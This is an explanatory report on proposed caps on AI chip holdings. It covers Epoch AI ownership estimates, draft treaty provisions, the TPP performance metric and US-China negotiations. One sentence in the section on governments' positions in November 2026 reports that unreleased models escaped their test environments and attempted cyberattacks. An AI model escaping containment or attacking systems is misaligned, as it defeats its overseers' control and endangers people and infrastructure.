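# Limits on National and Corporate Stockpiles of AI Chips

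## What a limit on AI chip holdings would limit

A stockpile limit on AI chips is a cap on all the AI chips that a state or company holds at one time, whether they are in use or in storage, and whatever they are used for. No such limit is in force anywhere. The idea is one of several proposals to slow or steer AI development by controlling the hardware it uses. Arms control treaties have set similar limits on missiles and tanks.

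### Chips, FLOP and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Both tasks consist largely of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does a great many of them in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (descendants of graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists. At full load, an AI chip uses roughly a kilowatt of power, about as much as a microwave oven.

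FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations hardware performs per second. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's estimate, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at peak speed would need some 16,000 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need 59 days at peak speed, or just under four months at half of peak, which is the rate Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* when they estimate the cost of training runs. This is why developers buy so many chips. Epoch AI says that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them. At the H100's release price, a hundred thousand cost $3.4 billion, not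 including the building or its cooling.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the figures below, instead compares 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them. This usually changes the ratio little, because halving the length of the numbers tends to double a chip's peak speed. These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

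### What the ceiling applies to

Three other kinds of cap resemble a stockpile limit. A cap on training runs limits the FLOP anyone may use to train one model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. A cap on facility size limits the computing capacity in one place, so a holder can comply by putting up more buildings. A cap on factory output limits how many new chips manufacturers may make in a given period but does not affect chips they have already sold.

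A company can comply with a cap on the size of each facility and still own many times that number of chips in total, which a stockpile limit would restrict. Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, one of several sites that have held the record for size, has a capacity of roughly 700,000. Google could fit all its chips into eight sites of that size.

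Unlike a cap on training runs, a stockpile limit restricts the speed of computation, not the total amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP or in FLOP/s, and a stockpile limit is the second kind. A patient holder can make up for low speed by running its chips for longer. A hundred H100s at half of peak would complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about eight months, and no ceiling that left a country with any AI industry would prevent that. A ceiling can, however, limit the size of the run that a holder can finish while the result is still worth having, and the number of copies of a finished model that the holder can run at once.

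The stock itself obeys simple bookkeeping:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − failed and retired chips − destroyed chips*

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If manufacturers deliver 30 million more over the next year, 1 million fail or go out of service (5%, chosen for easy arithmetic), and nobody destroys any, the stock will be 20 + 30 − 1 − 0 = 49 million. To finish the year at 20 million, the parties would have to destroy 29 million, more than the whole stock they began with, or stop nearly all deliveries. With no deliveries and no destruction, the stock would still be 19 million. The calculation for a single holder must also include chips bought from or sold to other holders.

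The 30 million figure is a reasonable guess. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, Jason Li estimated that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. His colleague Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, the new-chips term far outweighs the other terms in the equation, and a limit on holdings seems unlikely to last without some control over supply.

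### Who holds the world's AI chips

Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI infers the stock of chips from company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory use its data to arrive at a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". Of these, 15.7 million have a known owning company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

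Those figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting the New York Times, gives Chinese companies roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 1.12 million is also 5.5% of the total, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. The mistake is easy to make because the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by then.

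Ownership of AI chips is increasingly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs it designed itself. Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the top American firms. A worldwide limit on companies would therefore affect a handful of very large holders, at least at first.

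The ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 as not yet final. At Li's growth rate, its total is already far too low. Newer releases measure use and location instead of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the largest developers use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a data set from October 2026 that tracks chips through customs records. In that data set, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes for itself. The 10% is compatible with the 5% in the ownership series because the customs data sort chips by location, while the ownership series sorts them by the buyer's nationality. An American company can build in Malaysia, and a Chinese company can rent there.

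Smuggling widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of capacity had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total capacity. Epoch AI's main ownership figures exclude this estimate.

Anyone who wanted to write a ceiling on the basis of these numbers would run into several more gaps:

- Epoch AI adds up sales from 2022 onwards for Nvidia, from 2023 for Google and from 2024 for the other designers, and does not subtract chips that have since gone out of service. It argues that retirements matter little while the stock is growing this fast, which is reasonable now and would stop being reasonable under a limit.
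- It covers five designers. Meta and Microsoft also make AI chips of their own, in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI does not count them.
- A sale is not an installation. Chips can spend weeks or months between delivery and first use, and unsold stock in Nvidia's hands does not appear at all, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.
- Rented chips count towards the landlord. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers in the world, own hardly any of the chips they use, so they barely register as holders.
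- Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and every Huawei chip to China. For TPUs that will stop being true once Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, sells them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

The counts are also uncertain. For most individual estimates, the 90% range extends about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data records a cut in the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed volumes. A month later, the *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data records the removal of around 1 million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total, that had been included because of an error about Oracle. The data are very good for research, but a treaty would need more accurate counts, since a party could hide many chips within a 5% error.

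Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the stock to specific facilities. Governments could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, and states have tax records, police and spies. But the figure gives a fair idea of the gap between knowing how many chips a company owns and knowing where they are.

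### Limiting holdings or limiting use

The usual reason for limiting AI chips, rather than what people do with them, is that chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms. Models and training methods are harder to control, since anyone with access to a model's files can copy them and a new method can spread in a conversation. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre and for governments to halt production as a last resort.

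Checking how chips are used is much harder than counting them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways for one country to verify that another's data centres were not carrying out a large training run. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. They could also try to infer the type of job from a chip's power consumption, but this would probably fail against a state that was trying to deceive them. Scher and Thiergart judged the task difficult overall and expected most of the methods to need years of development. Inspectors who only had to count chips and install cameras to check that none left could begin at once if the host country let them in.

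A stockpile limit would also make it harder for a holder to abandon an agreement and quickly do what it prohibited. If the agreement restricted only how chips were used, the holder would still have all its chips and could start the forbidden run immediately. Under a stockpile limit, it would first have to acquire more chips, which other countries might notice.

An obvious objection to a limit is that most AI chips do harmless work. Epoch AI's essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the some 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and those companies use part of their share to answer customers' questions. The essay also guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's AI compute. Many of the remaining chips select advertisements and posts for people's feeds, support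 search engines, or serve businesses that rent them by the hour. National laboratories use big GPU clusters for ordinary science. A ceiling low enough to force chips out of service would leave many of these users worse off, though hardly any of them are training a frontier model.

Defenders of a limit can reply that chips doing harmless work could be switched to harmful work overnight. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let clusters of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. If a treaty exempted chips in harmless use, inspectors would have to check how chips were used, which would remove the main advantage of counting them.

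That reply answers the case for leaving harmless chips out of the count, but a limit would still hold back harmless work. Anyone who expects inspectors to become good at verifying how chips are used should prefer monitoring, which would let that work continue. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this in their draft, which gathers chips into monitored facilities and keeps today's AI services running. A limit on holdings makes most sense to someone who doubts that such monitoring will be ready in time, or who expects a party to expel the monitors. The objection about harmless work may also weaken over time, since Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's computing capacity within a few years.

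Any fixed ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms and training data improve, because the same amount of computing then produces a more capable model. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as hardware. A ceiling that keeps a state well short of some dangerous capability today might not do so in five years, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

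The lower the limit, the more undeclared chips matter. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is 0.05 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. It is only 0.2 per cent of a limit of 5 million, but half of a limit of 20,000.

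## What the draft agreements say about chip holdings

Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for an international agreement on AI hardware, some of them as full treaty texts. Their thresholds mostly apply to a single training run or to a group of chips that work together, and none of those discussed below applies to the total holdings of a country or company. The proposals are still relevant because a stockpile limit would need many of the same provisions: a definition of what to count, a register, and rules for moving chips. They show what their drafters think is necessary, which may be far from what governments would sign.

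### The thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sources on AI agreements and found compute thresholds in four of them. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) set the highest thresholds. Both would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP.

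The other two are much stricter. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. The table of thresholds lists their limit as a strict ban above 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's run, but their own discussion gives 10^25 only as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, since many of those are free to download and nobody can stop people from using them.

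| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Regulates training runs above | Bans processing speeds above | Regulates processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed | none listed |
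| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none listed | 16 H100-equivalents |

The bans on processing speed come closest to a limit on hardware. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would constrain developers more than the limit on training. Hardware running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, even at peak speed, so few developers would get near the training limit. Under Aguirre's figures, the same run would take about four months.

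A speed limit applies to chips that work together, though, so like a cap on facility size, it doesn't limit how many chips a company holds in total. If regulators enforced it site by site, Google could keep all its chips by spreading them across about 50 sites under Aguirre's figure, or about 500 under the figure in *A Narrow Path*.

The tools that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose also include production quotas, which would let governments decide in advance how many chips manufacturers may make or sell. Of the eight sources that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only theirs and the Scher draft include caps on production.

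*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Governments could similarly stop companies that refused oversight from building up a large concentration of chips. The agreement would restrict who may accumulate chips but not how many, so a certified country could buy all it could afford.

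Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce such a rule because there are few of them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while the goods handled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls on nuclear technology, each have between 6 and 59. He adds that his proposals would be much less useful if frontier training stopped needing ever more computing power, and the same is true of a stockpile limit.

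### Article V of the Scher draft

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the most detailed rules on physical chips. The draft sets up a coalition with an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates inspections.

Article V applies to "covered chip clusters". A cluster is covered if its chips exceed 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast network links connect them, or if they work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building would make the cluster covered.

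The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country finds its covered clusters and moves them into facilities that it has declared to the technical body. It may not break up a cluster to get under the line.
2. By the same deadline it files a register with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the way they connect to each other. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
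3. It opens the facilities to inspectors. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the technical body can tell it to use fewer.
4. Before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, it gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
5. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Owners would keep their property. A big data centre could stay where it is, with monitors on site. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

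Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This order would suit inspectors, who can find a huge data centre in days but may struggle to find sites with fewer than 100 chips. It would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

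### Why the line is at 16

The main reason is how long 16 H100s take to train a model. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half of peak speed, they reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require monitoring, in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in two years. An owner with an unmonitored set of this size could do a little more than the rules allow but would find a banned run impractical.

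Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would also not cross the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be a challenge, though they say the technical body might have to reduce it to 8. The body's director could do that immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

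The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is less secure than these reasons suggest. Ten sets of 16 chips sharing a job with perfect efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft forbids owners to link small sets in this way, and its memory limit is meant to make linking them harder, but inspectors would not monitor the sets themselves. Better algorithms are a bigger problem. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, and the size of the clusters worth monitoring falls with it. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and less than one after three.

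Article V also doesn't seem to require adding small sets of chips together. A company with 1,000 branches, each with 16 H100-equivalents, could apparently hold 16,000 without declaring any, as long as it had not divided them up to avoid the rule. A limit on total holdings would have to count these small sets.

### Why existing chips survive

Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips altogether by having governments stop production, destroy the existing stock, or do both. They decided against it because they want people to keep using today's AI services and because they think inspectors can track chips and check what they are used for. If inspectors could not tell how chips were being used, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

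Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that left the agreement and kept its chips might be able to build a dangerous system before others could intervene. If governments had scrapped the chips and the factories, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues don't think the extra warning time is clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. They call their choice a balance between effectiveness and political viability, and admit that it may not be the best one.

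Their choice depends heavily on inspection. They say the security features in current chips are too weak for remote monitoring, and that good ones are probably two to five years away. Until then, people would have to stand guard in data centres, including military ones.

One of their arguments for searching for old chips also supports a ceiling on holdings. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the total those chips make up, so the search is worthwhile even if, as critics say, new production will soon dwarf the existing stock. If that is right, the absolute number of monitored chips in a country that might expel the monitors would seem to matter too.

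The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift them once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and agreed on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to take development further. They leave the exact conditions open. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block the removal of the restrictions, though it could not stop the other from withdrawing from the agreement.

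### Totals, ratios and parity

The clause in the Scher draft closest to a stockpile limit is in Article VI, on production. It lets the Executive Council cap annual production of AI chips, while allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. If the council set production equal to losses, the world's stock would stay constant.

But the clause is optional, and both council members would have to agree to use it. It gives no number and doesn't divide the chips between countries. Elsewhere the draft presumes that the technical body will approve sales of chips between member countries, so a member could double its declared holdings by buying chips from other members. The rules on chip-making equipment are tighter, because a factory can produce chips for many years and a chip is useful for only a few.

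Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison supports the same conclusion. Their categories for the policies in eight sources include export controls, production caps and registries of chip locations, but not a cap on what a country or company may hold. They left out proposals that contain only one policy, so they could have missed a short paper arguing for such a cap.

The United States has used a ratio in its export rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and it limited shipments to 50% of the number sold in the United States (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). The United States set this limit without China's involvement, and it applied only to sales of one product, not to the total number of chips China could own. The Chinese government was reportedly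 unwilling to approve the purchases except in special cases, so the limit may not have made much difference.

Anyone negotiating national totals would have to choose a ratio, and the obvious ones would be hard to agree on. At the end of 2025 the five largest American owners held about 14.3 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies about 1.1 million. China has reason to reject a freeze, which would fix that ratio at roughly thirteen to one, or eight to one if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is added to China's total. The United States has reason to reject equal ceilings of 5 million, which would make the American companies give up more than 9 million while Chinese owners could add millions.

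### Would China agree, and would it comply?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is about deals to slow AI development, but its argument applies directly to a freeze on chips. Goldstein and Salib say China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and offer to drop the threat in return for a deal that slows both countries.

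Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* is more optimistic about an American lead, arguing that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Both views could be right, since a large lead might persuade China to negotiate but not to sign an agreement that gives up its chance of catching up. Negotiators could try ceilings that start unequal and converge by a fixed date, but an American president would then have to agree in advance to give up the lead.

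Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would gladly sign an agreement, partly because it is behind and would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down. They expect American courts to make American companies obey the agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this expected noncompliance with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance with arms control.

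Their technical objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology and can't be counted and capped like a weapon. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They conclude that computing time, model files, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article, with editing by the authors.)

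The phishing example is a good argument against rules on how people use AI. It is a much weaker argument against a limit on chips, because an inspector can count processors without knowing what they are used for. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on physical chips, including those already in circulation, and these controls too depend on knowing where chips go.

Their point about unequal enforcement is harder to answer. They mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over alleged false statements about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would go. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. An American company that broke a ceiling would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own employees. Foreign governments would find it much harder to catch a Chinese company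 protected by its own government, especially if it used Huawei chips made in China.

Scher and colleagues also expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they don't rely on voluntary declarations. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites, and inspectors could demand access on suspicion. These measures would find many of these sites, but probably not all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

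Dodge and Hochberg instead propose that the United States unilaterally deny China chips and chip-making technology, and press its allies to help. They estimate that the West's hold on the supply chain will last five to ten years, and that it will last ten only if enforcement improves. Their policy would therefore also gain time without settling what happens afterwards.

The two predictions about China are in some tension. A government that plans to cheat has little reason to refuse a deal because of the ranking it sets, since it would do so only if it expected the limits to constrain it. Both predictions could be right if China would welcome a loose agreement but resist one with intrusive inspections. In that case, its attitude to inspectors would be more informative than its enthusiasm for talks.

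Other writers dispute the rivalry assumed in both arguments. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, points out that each government fears attacks using the other's models and has begun to restrict its own most capable ones. He thinks both should welcome talks as a way out. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* rejects the idea of a race that America must win at all costs, and quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Vance's warning is about a pause by America, so it would apply to a mutual limit only if China broke the limit, which inspections would need to detect.

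### Where governments stood in November 2026

When Scher and colleagues published their draft in 2025, they said that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it. In September 2026, however, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI. Goldstein and Salib recount that these calls followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Slower development would not necessarily mean fewer chips, because a company could postpone a training run and keep adding chips to its data centres.

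CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to open a line of communication on AI safety. The White House said the presidents had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China objected to the new rules. At the meeting Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

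Accounts of Trump's position differ. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposes global rules that might constrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish basic safeguards. Both could be true if the safeguards are bilateral and weak, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its claim needs better confirmation.

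The governments remain far apart on chips themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new American restrictions could strain the improving relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

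## Counting chips or adding up their performance

A cap on total holdings needs a unit, and the choice of unit largely determines who is over the limit. The simplest unit is the number of chips. The others add up each chip's speed, total processing performance (TPP, a measure from US export controls), memory, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of memory) or electrical power. Chip makers publish most of these figures, so the units are easy to test on real hardware.

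### One upgrade and three holders

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and replaces each with a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family. It still has 100,000 chips. But Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so the company now has nearly 230,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 100,000 chips would allow this upgrade and every later one.

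If the company bought H200s instead, even a limit on total speed would not account for the extra memory. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, the H200 is practically as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80. The same number of chips would therefore have practically the same total speed but about three-quarters more memory.

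The unit also affects how holders rank. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and has 192 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, and Huawei rates it at 800 trillion operations per second, about 0.8 times the speed of an H100. The table compares three imaginary holders.

| Chips held | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
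| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 8.0 |
| Google TPUv7 | 50,000 | about 115,000 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 120,000 | about 97,000 | 15.4 |

The Huawei owner has the most chips and the most memory but ranks last by speed, where the TPU owner ranks first despite having the fewest chips.

Equal ceilings on the number of chips would favour whichever country had the faster chips. A country that relied on Huawei chips would do better under a limit on total speed, since each chip would use up less of its allowance, and worse under a limit on total memory.

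### How TPP works

TPP dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Scher and colleagues use the same measure in their draft agreement and give the formula as:

*TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length*

- **MacTOPS** is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C).
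- **The 2** follows an industry convention, which counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. It makes the result match the speeds on data sheets.
- **Non-sparse** means that the speed includes no bonus for skipping zeros. Some chips can leave out multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a set pattern, and makers often advertise the higher speed that results.
- **Bit length** is the number of bits in each of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

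At 16 bits, an H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Doubling that gives the usually quoted 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

TPP includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a limit in plain FLOP/s would have to specify a number format. An H100's TPP is about the same at 8 bits as at 16, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves. An H100-equivalent is a more readable way of writing a TPP of 15,824.

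This only works if halving the bit length doubles the speed, which is common in chip design but not guaranteed. If a chip ran six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, its TPP would be 50% higher at 4 bits. Scher and colleagues don't say which figure would count towards a cluster's size. For training runs, their rule is that developers must count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A stockpile limit could similarly use the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format.

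Earlier official measures did not last. The 2023 rule replaced a year-old measure that multiplied bits by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. Exporters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. Before that, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from four US departments abandoned a measure called MTOPS because it had not kept up with changes in computer design. It rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to special-order supercomputers that mattered more for national security. A treaty that might last for decades would need a procedure for changing its unit.

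### What a single number misses

Memory matters most when a chip runs a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored in 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, enough for about 69 tokens per second. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the chip's arithmetic units could produce about 14,000 tokens per second. With a single user, more than 99% of the chip's rated speed would go unused.

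Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. But every conversation takes up memory, so chips with more memory can serve more users at once. Two holders with the same TPP could therefore run very different numbers of copies of the same model.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that bandwidth also helps with training. Higher bandwidth makes larger models practical, lets developers use their chips more efficiently, and suits "mixture of experts" models, a memory-intensive design that improves capabilities.

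American officials no longer rely on TPP alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also declare each chip's memory capacity, its peak power and the bandwidth of its connections to other chips.

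Those connections matter because training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart describe linking 128 chips closely to each other but giving them only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. Its TPP would be the same as if the 128 chips were part of an enormous training cluster.

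Chips also never reach their rated speed in practice. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The fraction depends on the software, the network and the skill of the engineers. Rated speed is still the better basis for a limit, because a holder could easily make its chips look slow in a test of achieved speed and could improve its software after the inspectors had left.

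Scher and colleagues prefer operations per second because they think it is the most relevant difference between chip designs. They accept that memory matters for training, but less than speed does. This is reasonable for an agreement mainly about training runs, but less convincing for a limit also meant to restrict how many copies of a model a holder can run.

For some chips, though, the draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is much stricter than its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If only speed counted, an owner of AMD's MI325X chips could keep 12 of them without monitoring. But each has 256 gigabytes of memory, so five reach the memory limit. The memory limit also lets an owner of H200s keep only nine, instead of about 16.

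### Where AI chips end and other chips begin

No clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues include GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, and perhaps hardware designed for another purpose that works well for AI, but they leave the precise definition to an annex. Their rules on producing and selling AI chips depend on that definition. Monitoring mostly doesn't, because any group of chips that can train or run AI models and exceeds the threshold must be monitored, even if the maker doesn't call them AI chips.

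A limit on a country's total holdings has no such minimum, and many small chips can add up to a large total. The 2023 export rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. A country with 10 million gaming cards, each with a TPP of 2,400, would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

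Almost none of that capacity would be available for training a frontier model, because the cards would be in people's homes, on ordinary internet connections, and even Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Scher and Thiergart worry that someone might pool gaming cards anyway, as cryptocurrency miners have done, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis. A treaty could reasonably ignore cards in private homes but count them once someone puts a few hundred in one building.

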